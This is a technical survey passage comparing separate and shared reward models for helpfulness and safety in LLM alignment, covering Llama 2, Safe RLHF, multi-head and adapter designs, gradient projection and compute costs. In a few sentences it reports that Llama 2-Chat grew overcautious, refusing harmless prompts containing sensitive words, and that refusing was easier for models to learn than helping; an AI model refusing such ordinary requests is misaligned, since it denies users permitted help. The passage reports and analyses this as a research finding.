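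The training data explain much of this. Touvron and colleagues trained the helpfulness model on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons and equal parts of other data sampled from Meta's safety comparisons and public datasets. They trained the safety model on Meta's safety data and Anthropic's harmlessness data, with only 10% helpfulness data. The helpfulness model therefore had more opportunity to learn about safety than the safety model had to learn about helpfulness.

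Llama 2 only partly separates the attributes. Its two reward models each output a single score, but Meta trained each one on both kinds of comparison, in different proportions. This may be why, unlike Anthropic's specialists, neither model fell below 50% on the other attribute.

The makeup of the safety data is another reason for the small gap on safety. Meta's annotators also labeled each response as safe or unsafe. The preferred response was safe and the other unsafe in 18% of the pairs, both were safe in 47%, and both were unsafe in 35%. The safety model's accuracy differs greatly between these groups:

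| Pair | Share of safety data | Safety model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Safe response preferred to unsafe one | 18% | 94.3 |
| Both responses safe | 47% | 56.9 |
| Both responses unsafe | 35% | 59.9 |

Weighting the accuracies by these shares gives 64.7, close to the reported average of 64.5. The average thus depends mostly on pairs in which both responses are safe or both are unsafe. When both are safe, annotators may well choose the more useful one, which a helpfulness model can predict. If the two models were equally accurate on both kinds of pair, the safety model would need a lead of about 9 points on the other 18%, where only one response is safe, to produce the whole 1.7-point gap. Touvron and colleagues give this breakdown only for the safety model, so its true lead on that 18% is unknown.

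"Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models" reports that the 10% of helpfulness data in the safety reward model's training mix was especially useful for pairs in which both responses were safe. Those pairs must be judged on quality, which a model trained only to avoid harm may never learn to do. This is a small case of transfer between attributes in a system that developers often cite as an example of keeping them separate.

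Touvron and colleagues suggest that the tension between helpfulness and safety may confuse a single model, because it would have to distinguish adversarial prompts from safe ones as well as choose the better response. They say that separate models make the task easier. But their reward-model results include no jointly trained baseline, with either one head or two, so the accuracies can't be used to test this explanation. In an appendix, they plot the two models' scores against each other and give two examples of disagreement. In one, a user asks how a Ponzi scheme works and how its masterminds set it up. A response that explains the steps scores 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety, but two heads on one backbone could produce the same scores.

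Touvron and colleagues also added a term to the safety model's loss that trains the model to classify responses as safe or unsafe. The share of unsafe responses scoring below 0.5 rose from 73.0% to 90.4%, and accuracy on pairs rose from 63.7% to 64.5%. The added term makes the safety score's cutoff more meaningful and doesn't require a second backbone.

### Separate labels in Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the attributes earlier, during labeling. Annotators first checked each response against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violations and financial crime, and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any category. They then ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

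Unlike in HH-RLHF, both rankings cover the same pairs, so developers can count label conflicts directly. This also removes a shortcut in which a model scores responses to risky prompts only for harmlessness.

Dai and colleagues trained two models that both started from LLaMA-7B. The reward model learned the helpfulness rankings with the Bradley–Terry loss. The other, which they call the cost model, gives higher scores to more harmful responses. If $y_1$ is the more harmful response in a pair, $y_2$ is the other one, and $s_i$ is $+1$ for a response labeled harmful and $-1$ for one labeled safe, the cost model's loss is

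$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_1)-C(x,y_2)\big) + \log\sigma\big(s_1 C(x,y_1)\big) + \log\sigma\big(s_2 C(x,y_2)\big)\Big]$$

The first term ranks the responses. The other two push the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of safe ones below it, so that zero marks the boundary. This amounts to comparing each response with an imaginary one exactly on the boundary.

Over three rounds, Dai and colleagues collected new labels, retrained both models and continued training the language model, which they called Beaver. The reward model ranked between 75.7% and 78.1% of test pairs correctly, and the cost model between 74.2% and 76.1%. The cost model classified 95.6% of single responses correctly in the first round but about 85% in the next two, after researchers began writing prompts that attacked the language model.

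Counts in the 2024 conference version of *Safe RLHF* work out to 15% of pairs having one safe and one unsafe response in the first round, and also show a fall to 11% by the third. As a language model becomes safer, its own responses supply fewer direct contrasts between safe and unsafe behavior. This affects the labels for a harmlessness head as much as those for a separate cost model.

To test whether separating helpfulness from safety was useful, Dai and colleagues took the responses from the first round and asked annotators for one overall preference per pair instead of two. They then used standard RLHF to train a language model on these preferences. Annotators agreed on 61.7% of the overall judgments, compared with 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety. The share of annotations that the researchers approved in quality checks fell from at least 90% to below 80%. The trained model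 became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than it did with Safe RLHF.

The agreement rates are good evidence for separate labels. An annotator who gives one overall verdict has to decide how much each attribute matters, and people weigh them differently. But the language models being compared were trained with different labels, numbers of reward models and reinforcement learning objectives, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from using two networks. A multi-head model could have learned from the same separate labels.

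Human evaluators judged 53.1% of the original language model's responses harmful, compared with 2.5% of Beaver's after the third round, and ratings of helpfulness also rose. These results show that separate models can support successful training, but none of these experiments tested whether a shared backbone would have done as well.

### Turning two scores into one reward

Touvron and colleagues combined their two scores with a switch. They tagged prompts that might elicit unsafe responses and defined the reward from the safety score $R_s$ and the helpfulness score $R_h$, which both lie between 0 and 1:

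$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_s(x,y) & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag or } R_s(x,y) < 0.15 \\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They then converted this number to log-odds and standardized it. The tag would make a large difference for the response about Ponzi schemes. With the tag, the reward before standardizing is the log-odds of 0.21, or −1.3. Without it, the safety score of 0.21 is just above the threshold, so the reward is the log-odds of 0.98, or 3.9.

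The tag serves as the router that the XSTest results pointed to a need for. In reinforcement learning, the developer chooses the prompts and often knows which collection each came from, and can therefore do some of the routing in advance. The finished language model no longer needs the tag, but it has to learn when each kind of behavior is appropriate.

On tagged prompts, the safety model's score alone determines whether a thoughtful explanation ranks above a bare refusal, so the model's 56.9% accuracy on pairs of safe responses is a practical weakness. Relying on that score alone also gave Meta a reason to include helpfulness data in the safety model's training.

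On untagged prompts, the 0.15 threshold is a fallback for catching unsafe responses. In Meta's safety test, 55% of unsafe responses scored below it, and 89% of the responses below it were unsafe. The other 45% of unsafe responses would get their helpfulness score as the reward if their prompts had no tag.

The 89% may not hold for ordinary prompts either. About 44% of the responses in Meta's safety data are unsafe, so these figures imply that roughly 5% of safe responses fall below the threshold. If only 1% of responses to untagged prompts were unsafe and the same error rates applied, about 9% of the flagged responses would be unsafe. The real share is probably higher, because safe responses to everyday questions should be easier to recognize.

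Using two reward models did not prevent Llama 2-Chat from becoming too cautious. As Touvron and colleagues added safety data to its training, it refused dangerous requests more often but also became more conservative about harmless prompts with sensitive words, such as a question about a dessert called "sex in a pan". Anthropic had earlier encountered a similar problem with a single score.

Safe RLHF replaces the switch with a constraint. Dai and colleagues maximize average helpfulness while keeping average cost below a limit:

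$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] + d \le 0$$

The constant $d$ sets how strict the limit is. Dai and colleagues used 0 in the first round and 3 in the next two, when the average cost had to fall below −3. They enforced the limit with a penalty weight $\lambda$ that changes during training. The language model learns from a combination of $R$ and $-\lambda C$. $\lambda$ rises when the model's responses are too harmful on average. It falls when they are within the limit, so that helpfulness counts for more.

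Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF with fixed weights, using the reward $R - \nu C$ with seven values of $\nu$ from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one attribute but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still lost to Safe RLHF in comparisons judged by GPT-4. The methods used the same design of reward and cost models, so this comparison is better evidence about the combination rule than the earlier one is about separate networks.

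In theory, however, a constraint has no advantage over a well-chosen fixed weight. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, study the constrained problem with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For any given $\lambda$, the best language model is

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y) - \lambda C(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

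Average cost provably never rises as $\lambda$ grows, so a developer can find the right $\lambda$ by binary search on a small set of prompts and then treat $R - \lambda C$ as an ordinary reward. In this idealized setting, a fixed weight equal to that $\lambda$ gives the same best language model as the constraint. Safe RLHF's lead over the seven fixed weights must then come from finding a better weight than any of the seven, or from how the weight changes during training.

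A limit on average cost can be met while some responses are still harmful. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give a harmful answer or a refusal to a risky request. The answer has reward 2 and cost 3, the refusal has reward 0 and cost −1, and $\beta$ is 1. With no penalty on cost, the best language model gives the answer 88% of the time. To bring the average cost down to 0, the share of answers must fall to 25%, which requires $\lambda \approx 0.77$. The constraint is then satisfied, but one response in four is still harmful, because the negative cost of the refusals offsets the cost of the harmful answers. A stricter limit lowers the share, and Dai and colleagues describe their average constraint as a substitute for one that would apply to every response.

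Chittepu and colleagues use the calibrated reward without retraining the language model. They report that it improves the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, and that best-of-$n$ sampling works best among the methods that leave the model unchanged. The calibration may fail if users send prompts unlike those in the calibration set. Neither this method nor Llama 2's switch depends on where the two scores come from, so both could use a multi-head model.

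### Interference in the language model

Separate reward models prevent attributes from interfering with each other in the scoring networks. But the language model trained on the scores is still one network, and training it for one attribute can make it worse on another.

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a simple condition for when this happens. Let $s$ be the combined score and $r_m$ the score for attribute $m$. After a small training step of size $\eta$, the average of $r_m$ changes by approximately

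$$\eta\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y}(r_m, s)\big]$$

The covariance is over the language model's own responses to a prompt. An attribute improves if responses with high combined scores also tend to score well on it, and gets worse if they tend to score badly.

For helpfulness and cost, the condition limits which weights can improve both attributes at once. Suppose the combined score is $R - \lambda C$, the two scores have the same variance, and their correlation is $\rho > 0$, so more helpful responses are usually more harmful. Helpfulness then improves if $\lambda < 1/\rho$, and harmlessness improves if $\lambda > \rho$. Any weight between 0.5 and 2 improves both at first if the correlation is 0.5, but the weight has to be between 0.9 and 1.11 if the correlation is 0.9. The correlation also changes as the language model learns, so a weight that works early in training can stop working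 later.

Lu and Jiang tested nine ways of combining objectives when training language models to solve mathematics problems accurately, concisely and clearly. The methods included fixed weights and a Lagrangian method like the one Safe RLHF uses. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, eight of the nine methods made the responses shorter and clearer but less accurate, and the ninth failed to learn. With the same procedure on the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, most methods improved all three objectives, and only fixed weights caused interference. Accuracy fell on all but one of the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

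The choice of language model therefore mattered at least as much as the combination rule. Interference also occurred when the objectives' gradients did not strongly conflict, which is another reason not to rely on gradient conflict to predict it. Lu and Jiang suggest that training favors whichever objective is easiest to improve. They propose raising an objective's weight when its covariance falls too low. With this change, accuracy on the mathematics test fell 10.1 points from its peak, compared with 14.9 points without it.

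Conciseness and clarity differ from safety, so the size of these effects may not carry over to it. But the covariance condition doesn't depend on the attributes or on the design of the reward model. Two heads would put the same pressure on the language model as two separate networks that assign the same scores. Bai and colleagues' account of overcautious language models fits this pattern, since refusing was easier to learn than helping.

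### Shared reward models and later practice

Several well-known public reward models each use one shared backbone to score several attributes. ArmoRM, which Haoxiang Wang and colleagues released in 2024, predicts ratings of 19 attributes, including helpfulness and safety, from the features of one 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 backbone. A small network weights each attribute according to the prompt, so safety can count more for a risky request and helpfulness more for an ordinary one.

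ArmoRM's developers started from a reward model already trained on preferences and froze its backbone while fitting the attribute outputs. Fitting the attributes therefore could neither cause interference between them in the backbone nor improve its features. ArmoRM's success suggests that features learned from overall preferences already contain much of the information needed to score individual attributes. It provides little evidence about the effect of training a backbone on several attributes at once.

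NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 reward models, also from 2024, have one output for each of the five HelpSteer2 ratings. NVIDIA built them on Llama 3 70B and on its own 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4, so the shared design has worked on very large backbones. But the five ratings mostly agree, and none measures safety. Later that year, NVIDIA released a 70-billion-parameter reward model that gives a single score.

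Meta also changed its design. For Llama 3 in 2024, it trained one reward model to cover different capabilities, using the same loss as Llama 2 but without the term that had set larger score gaps for stronger preferences. The change doesn't show that one reward model works better than two, because Meta also had new base models and new preference data, and it used direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on comparisons without using a reward model in that step. Even if two reward models were more accurate and suited Llama 2's reinforcement learning, Llama 3 may not have needed them.

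Some developers still use separate models. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* pairs a large helpfulness model with a much smaller safety model, which a single backbone would not allow. DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness and safety models learn from different kinds of labels and score different text. The helpfulness model scores only the final answer, while the safety model also scores the reasoning before it. Because the inputs differ, a shared backbone would have to process each response twice, which would remove one of the main practical benefits of sharing. DeepSeek may have used two models for reasons unrelated to interference.

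## Designs between full sharing and full separation

A developer who suspects interference in a shared backbone can give each attribute some parameters of its own without training a complete second model. The table lists several ways to do this, ordered by how much of the network is specific to one attribute.

| Private to each attribute | What these parameters can correct | What they can't correct |
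|---|---|---|
| Linear head | The weight of each backbone feature and the scale of the score | Missing features and missing interactions between features |
| Multi-layer head | Also how features interact | Information that the backbone discarded |
| Transformer head | Also which tokens matter, if the head reads them separately | Information missing from the tokens' vectors |
| Low-rank adapter | The features themselves, in every layer with an adapter | Changes too complex for a small adapter |
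| Complete model | Every parameter, and even the choice of base model | Flaws in the attribute's own labels |

### What a head can correct

A harmlessness head should score a refusal above an answer when a request is dangerous and below it when the request is innocent. Suppose the backbone supplies two features: $u$, which is $+1$ for a refusal and $-1$ for an answer, and $v$, which is $+1$ for a dangerous request and $-1$ for an innocent one. A linear head computes $w_1u + w_2v$. Both responses to a request have the same $v$, so it cancels when we subtract one score from the other and can't affect which response scores higher. The refusal's score minus the answer's is $2w_1$, whether the request is dangerous or innocent.

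A linear head can do the job only if the backbone also supplies the product $uv$. A head with one hidden layer can compute the product itself:

$$uv = \max(0,\,u+v) + \max(0,\,-u-v) - 1$$

With this score, the refusal leads by 2 on dangerous requests and trails by 2 on innocent ones. But if the backbone discards $v$, no head can recover it, however many layers the head has, because a head always gives two inputs with the same features the same score.

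Freezing the backbone, as in ArmoRM, prevents attributes from interfering with each other, but it also prevents one attribute's labels from improving another's predictions. Each head's loss then depends only on that head's parameters, so training the heads together gives the same result as training them one at a time. If the backbone is trainable, private heads can account for some of the disagreement between attributes, but every attribute's loss still changes the shared features.

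### Experiments with different heads

An early example is the moderation classifier that OpenAI built in 2022 to detect eight categories of unwanted content, such as violence and self-harm. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe it in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. They replaced the last layer of a small GPT model with eight networks, each with 256 hidden units and one output. They report that this design avoided interference between categories better than one deeper network with eight outputs, and needed fewer parameters.

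Markov and colleagues give no figures for this comparison, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Private hidden units may have mattered most for rare categories, because common ones could easily dominate a hidden layer that all eight shared. Self-harm, for example, appeared in only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled.

OpenAI followed this classifier in 2024 with a moderation model that is built on GPT-4o and also handles images. In 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open models that take the moderation policy as part of their input, so a developer can change the categories without adding heads.

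*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* gives figures for separate heads, though its critic predicts the rewards of unfinished images instead of scoring text. The table shows the rewards the image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, achieved with each version of the critic. CLIP measures how well an image matches its prompt, HPSv2.1 predicts human preference, and GenEval checks whether the image contains what the prompt asked for.

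| Critic | CLIP | HPSv2.1 | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 0.2250 | 0.1727 | 0.1558 |
| One head for all three rewards | 0.2804 | 0.3138 | 0.4238 |
| One head per reward | 0.2896 | 0.3441 | 0.4986 |

The single head achieved 78% to 86% of the improvement that separate heads did. All runs lasted 300 iterations, and the paper describes progress with a single head as slow, so longer training might have narrowed the gap. The two versions differ in the number of heads, so comparing them gives little evidence about how many layers a private head should have.

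*IntelliAsk* (Sharma, Vats and colleagues, 2026) compares head types in a reward model trained to judge the questions that reviewers ask about research papers. Experts labeled 572 questions yes or no on three attributes: whether answering takes real thought (effort), whether the question cites specifics from the paper (evidence), and whether it concerns the paper's actual content (grounding). Each attribute had its own head on the backbone, gpt-oss-20b, an open model with about 20 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy with ordinary multi-layer heads and with transformer heads. Some versions pooled the vectors of the last 50 or 128 tokens into one.

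| Head | Backbone | Tokens pooled | Effort | Evidence | Grounding | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer | Frozen | None | 61 | 64 | 61 | 62 |
| Multi-layer | Frozen | 50 | 64 | 67 | 64 | 65 |
| Multi-layer | Trainable | None | 64 | 65 | 60 | 63 |
| Multi-layer | Trainable | 50 | 65 | 69 | 67 | 67 |
| Multi-layer | Trainable | 128 | 64 | 68 | 66 | 66 |
| Transformer | Frozen | None | 68 | 68 | 70 | 69 |
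| Transformer | Frozen | 50 | 70 | 76 | 70 | 72 |
| Transformer | Frozen | 128 | 69 | 77 | 67 | 71 |
| Transformer | Trainable | None | 71 | 69 | 70 | 70 |
| Transformer | Trainable | 50 | 71 | 78 | 70 | 73 |
| Transformer | Trainable | 128 | 70 | 78 | 68 | 72 |

With a frozen backbone and 50 pooled tokens, the transformer head raised mean accuracy by 7 points. Training the backbone as well added only 2 points with the multi-layer head and 1 with the transformer head. The transformer head splits the same pooled vector of 2,880 numbers into segments and applies attention between them, so its advantage must come from how it processes the vector, not from access to more of the text.

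The small gain from a trainable backbone could be chance. A 70% accuracy measured on all 572 questions would have a standard error of 1.9 points, and the test set was smaller than that, so its standard error was larger. A few hundred labels are also very few for adapting a network of this size.

A bigger problem with these accuracies is that some of the difference between the heads may reflect how readily each one predicts no. In the annotation study, Sharma and colleagues compared questions from human reviewers with questions from three language models, and the experts rated most of the language models' questions poorly. If each source supplied a quarter of the questions, the reported ratings imply that only about 29% deserved a yes for effort, 18% for evidence and 29% for grounding. A model that always predicted no would then average about 75%, higher than any mean in the table. The test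 set may have had a different mix, but the untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored 30, 26 and 28, close to what a model would score on an equal mix by always predicting yes.

### A low-rank adapter for each attribute

A head works on whatever the backbone produces, whereas an adapter changes how the backbone produces it. In LoRA, a layer that multiplied its input $h$ by a fixed matrix $W$ now computes

$$(W + BA)\,h$$

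where $A$ has $r$ rows and $B$ has $r$ columns. If $W$ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and $r$ is 8, the adapter has 65,536 trainable numbers and $W$ has 16.8 million. A harmlessness adapter can make an early layer detect danger even if the helpfulness adapter makes the same layer ignore it. The limit is that $BA$ can change the layer's output in at most $r$ directions.

If each adapter learns only from its own attribute, the attributes can't interfere with each other, but they can't help each other either. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *UniARM*, compared this arrangement with two that share more. Their reward models score a response token by token and steer a frozen language model while it writes. With separate reward models $\pi_i$ and a weight $\alpha_i$ for each attribute, the probability of the next token is

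$$\tilde\pi(y_t) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t)\,\prod_i \pi_i(y_t)^{\alpha_i/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward models steer. They tested three designs:

- GenARM trains an independent reward model for each attribute.
- PARM trains one reward model with a shared low-rank part and a small private matrix per attribute.
- UniARM has no private parameters. It computes shared features $h'$ with a low-rank adapter, then rescales and shifts them to $(1+\gamma)\odot h' + \eta$. It calculates $\gamma$ and $\eta$ from a description of the attributes and their weights.

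The safety task covered helpfulness and harmlessness, and the assistant task added humor. Hypervolume measures how good and how varied the achievable tradeoffs are. The match score is the average inner product between the weights a user requests and the rewards the responses receive.

| Design | Safety, hypervolume | Safety, match | Assistant, hypervolume | Assistant, match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
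| GenARM | 97.68 | 1.78 | 97.37 | 1.07 |
| PARM | 108.95 | 2.75 | 119.16 | 1.21 |
| UniARM | 129.16 | 3.58 | 125.62 | 1.34 |

More sharing gave better results on every measure. The methods ranked in the same order when the 7-billion-parameter reward models for the safety task steered a 65-billion-parameter language model, though UniARM's lead over PARM in hypervolume shrank from 18.5% to 9.1%.

The designs differ in training as well as in sharing. UniARM was trained on many different mixtures of the attributes, while GenARM's reward models were first combined when they were used to steer the language model. A fairer test of separation would put all the weight on one attribute, because GenARM then uses a single reward model and doesn't have to combine any. Hypervolume and the match score merge the results of these single-attribute cases with those of the mixtures. Both are also computed from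 the text that the language model wrote, so they don't show how accurately each reward model ranks pairs.

An ablation of UniARM shows that computing new shared features works better than only adjusting existing ones. Xie and colleagues removed the low-rank adapter that computes the shared features and gave its rank to the part that rescales and shifts them. This version, which could only adjust the frozen model's features, had a hypervolume of 99.52 on the safety task, compared with 123.53 for the version with both parts. Neither version used the extra training loss on overall preferences that raised the full UniARM to 129.16.

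Attributes can interfere with each other even when each has its own adapter, depending on which losses update that adapter. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) describes a language model, not a reward model, with one adapter per objective on a frozen base. Training mixes the adapters according to the chosen weights and scores each response on all objectives. The combined score updates every adapter with a nonzero weight, so each one can learn from all the objectives.

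### Telling the model which attribute to score

A developer can also name the attribute in the input. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a single reward model that receives a different system prompt for each kind of preference, as an alternative to training several preference models. The prompt passes through every layer, so the backbone can compute different features for different attributes, whereas separate heads on a shared backbone all receive the same features. But the attributes share all the parameters, so training on one can still make the model worse at scoring another. The model also has to process the response again for each attribute.

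The closest thing to a test of this design against separate networks comes from image generation. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses direct preference optimization, in which the generator also serves as the reward model. Its implicit score for an image is the logarithm of how much more probable the image has become since training began. The paper's method, MCDPO, gives the generator a text description of whether the preferred image in a pair wins, loses or ties on each of five attributes. One attribute is a person's choice between the images, and the other four are automatic scores.

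For each attribute, Jang and colleagues also trained a specialist model with the same architecture. The table shows how often each model's images beat those of the original Stable Diffusion 1.5. PickScore and HPSv2 estimate overall preference, the aesthetic score rates visual appeal, and CLIP measures the match with the prompt.

| Measure | Specialist in this attribute | MCDPO, asked to win on all five | MCDPO, asked to win on this one |
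|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 80.7 | 86.2 | 78.1 |
| Aesthetic | 88.1 | 91.8 | 95.8 |
| HPSv2 | 88.0 | 93.4 | 85.6 |
| CLIP | 49.3 | 57.6 | 59.0 |

On this evidence, the shared network is about as good as separate ones. When the target was a single attribute, as it was for each specialist, the shared model did better on two measures and worse on two. It predicted people's choices correctly 58.7% of the time, compared with 57.8% for the specialist. The paper emphasizes that the shared model beat these specialists on their own measures, but it did so when the target was all five attributes, and measures of overall quality such as PickScore and HPSv2 rise when other attributes improve.

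Conditioning did help with label conflict. When Jang and colleagues trained only on pairs whose attributes disagreed, the average win rate fell from 81.1 to 77.0 for MCDPO and from 66.7 to 59.0 for ordinary preference optimization, which uses one overall label.

To prevent interference between attributes, MCDPO also had to hide some of them at random during training by marking them as ties. Without this step, the win rate on the aesthetic score rose from 91.8 to 96.0, while the win rate on CLIP dropped from 57.6 to 49.2. The researchers attribute this to aesthetics being easier to learn and dominating the updates.

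### Projecting conflicting gradients

Another approach leaves the architecture alone and changes the updates. PCGrad, which *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) introduced, checks whether the gradients of two tasks have a negative inner product. If they do, it removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}\,g_2, \qquad g_2' = g_2 - \frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\|g_1\|^2}\,g_1$$

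Take $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-0.5, 1)$. Their inner product is −0.5, and the squared length of $g_2$ is 1.25, so

$$g_1' = (1, 0) + 0.4\,(-0.5, 1) = (0.8, 0.4)$$

The inner product of $g_1'$ with $g_2$ is $-0.4 + 0.4 = 0$, so $g_1'$ no longer conflicts with the second task. The same adjustment to $g_2$ gives $g_2' = (0, 1)$. Training then steps along the sum of $g_1'$ and $g_2'$, which is $(0.8, 1.4)$, instead of the $(0.5, 1)$ that plain joint training would use.

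This sum equals $1.5\,g_1 + 1.4\,g_2$. With two tasks, projection always gives a weighted sum of the original gradients, with weights that change from step to step. A developer could therefore plausibly get much the same result by choosing good fixed weights for the losses.

Projection also can't satisfy two attributes that need different values, $a$ and $b$, of the same parameter. When the parameter is between $a$ and $b$, the two gradients point in opposite directions, so each projection removes the whole gradient and the parameter stays where it is. Fixing this would require private parameters or a backbone that can represent both values.

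*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) later compared PCGrad and several similar methods with adding the losses together. None did consistently better, in either supervised or reinforcement learning, once the simple method had standard regularization and stabilization techniques. On a two-task image benchmark, for instance, the confidence intervals over ten runs overlapped. Kurin and colleagues suggest that these methods mostly work by reducing overfitting, which techniques that need less computation can also do.

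*Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) similarly found that well-chosen loss weights matched the specialized methods on language and vision tasks. It attributes some of the earlier reported gains to poorly tuned baselines. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) adds that handling each task's gradient separately uses a lot of memory, while fixed weights add no overhead during training.

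Cai and colleagues got results more favorable to projection. They applied PCGrad either to the whole model's gradient or separately to each module, such as one layer's attention block, in reinforcement learning experiments on mathematics and chat and in one that added instruction following. The table shows average scores over all their benchmarks.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, two domains | Qwen-2.5-7B, two domains | Llama-3.1-8B, three domains |
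|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mixing | 25.9 | 40.4 | 27.3 |
| Projection, whole model | 30.1 | 44.2 | 30.3 |
| Projection, each module | 30.2 | 44.9 | 32.6 |

Both kinds of projection beat plain mixing by at least 3 points, but the gains were uneven. About two thirds of the module-level improvement for Qwen came from one chat benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, where the score rose from 26.2 to 59.3. The mathematics average rose by only 1.1 points. Cai and colleagues varied the proportions of the training data but did not compare projection with tuned loss weights, so their experiment doesn't contradict the earlier findings.

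The evidence for plain weighting is strongest in supervised learning, which includes training a multi-head reward model. In Zhang and colleagues' joint model, both heads gained from sharing a backbone with only a fixed loss weight. A developer who sees one head losing accuracy should therefore try different loss weights before trying projection.

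## What separate models cost and what they add

Giving each attribute its own backbone prevents attributes from interfering with each other in the reward models, without tuning loss weights. It also takes more memory and computation, and how much more depends mainly on the number of attributes.

### Memory and computation

At two bytes per parameter, a backbone with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB. A linear head on a feature vector of 4,096 entries has 4,096 weights and takes up about 8 KB, roughly one two-millionth as much.

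Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, give general formulas for $k$ scores. Let $M$ be the number of parameters in the backbone, $L$ the number in a head and $A$ the number in a low-rank adapter. The totals are

$$\text{heads: } M + kL \qquad \text{adapters: } M + kL + kA \qquad \text{separate models: } k(M+L)$$

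The table applies them to two attributes and to nineteen, the number ArmoRM scores. The adapters have rank 8 and modify four 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in each of 32 layers, so they take up about 17 MB per attribute. The last two columns give the number of arithmetic operations needed to score a 1,000-token text.

| Design | Memory, 2 attributes | Memory, 19 attributes | Operations, 2 attributes | Operations, 19 attributes |
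|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads on one backbone | 16 GB | 16 GB | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 1.6 × 10¹³ |
| One adapter per attribute | 16.03 GB | 16.3 GB | 3.2 × 10¹³ | 3.0 × 10¹⁴ |
| Separate models | 32 GB | 304 GB | 3.2 × 10¹³ | 3.0 × 10¹⁴ |

Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so passing 1,000 tokens through a backbone with 8 billion parameters takes about 2 × 8 billion × 1,000 = 1.6 × 10¹³ operations. Attention between tokens adds about 3% at this length. A multi-head model such as SMORM gets all its scores from a single pass. Adapters save memory but not computation, because each one changes the features inside the backbone and so needs its own pass.

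Two separate models fit on one 80 GB GPU. Nineteen would need at least four such GPUs for their parameters alone.

### The rest of the training run

*HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lists the four models a PPO run typically holds in memory: the language model being trained (the actor), a frozen copy of it from the start of training (the reference model), the reward model, and a critic that predicts the reward.

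The reference and reward models need only their parameters in memory, while the actor and critic also need gradients and the optimizer's running averages. In a common setup, a model in training takes 16 bytes per parameter and a frozen one takes 2. A 7-billion-parameter model then takes 112 GB in training and 14 GB when frozen.

Safe RLHF uses six models: the actor, the reference model, the reward model, the cost model and two critics. Dai and colleagues made the reward and cost models the same size as the 7-billion-parameter actor. By default, the training script from PKU-Alignment, the team behind Safe RLHF, initializes one critic from the reward model and the other from the cost model. The table compares this setup with a run that has one reward model and one critic, leaving out intermediate activations and any duplicates on different GPUs.

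| | One reward model, one critic | Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Models in training | 224 GB | 336 GB |
| Frozen models | 28 GB | 42 GB |
| Total | 252 GB | 378 GB |

Safe RLHF needs 126 GB more, of which the cost model takes 14 GB and its critic takes 112 GB. Replacing the reward and cost models with two heads on one backbone would save less than 4% of the total. The developer could save much more by sharing a backbone between the critics, or by combining the two scores into one reward, as Meta did for Llama 2, and using a single critic.

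Reward models account for more of the memory use when they are larger than the actor. Sheng and colleagues mention runs that pair a 7-billion-parameter actor with 70-billion-parameter critics and reward models. A second reward model of that size takes up 140 GB, more than the actor needs for training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues could not run PPO with three separate 7-billion-parameter reward models because they did not have enough memory to load all three.

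Computation follows a similar pattern. Suppose all the models are the same size, and count one forward pass over a response as one unit. Generating the response takes one unit, and running it through the reference model, the reward model and the critic takes one unit each. Training the actor and the critic takes about three units each, because the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. The total is about 10 units. A second reward model adds 1, and a second critic adds 4. Eighteen more reward models would nearly triple the total, from 10 to 28.

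These counts overstate how much a second reward model slows training. The actor generates one token at a time and reads its parameters from memory at every step, while a reward model processes the finished response in a single pass. Generation therefore takes up a much larger share of the time than of the operations. *RLHFSpec* (2025) reports that generation takes more than 68.4% of RLHF time. Gholipour et al. (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, measured 49% for a 32-billion-parameter model and 58% when they lengthened its responses to imitate extended reasoning.

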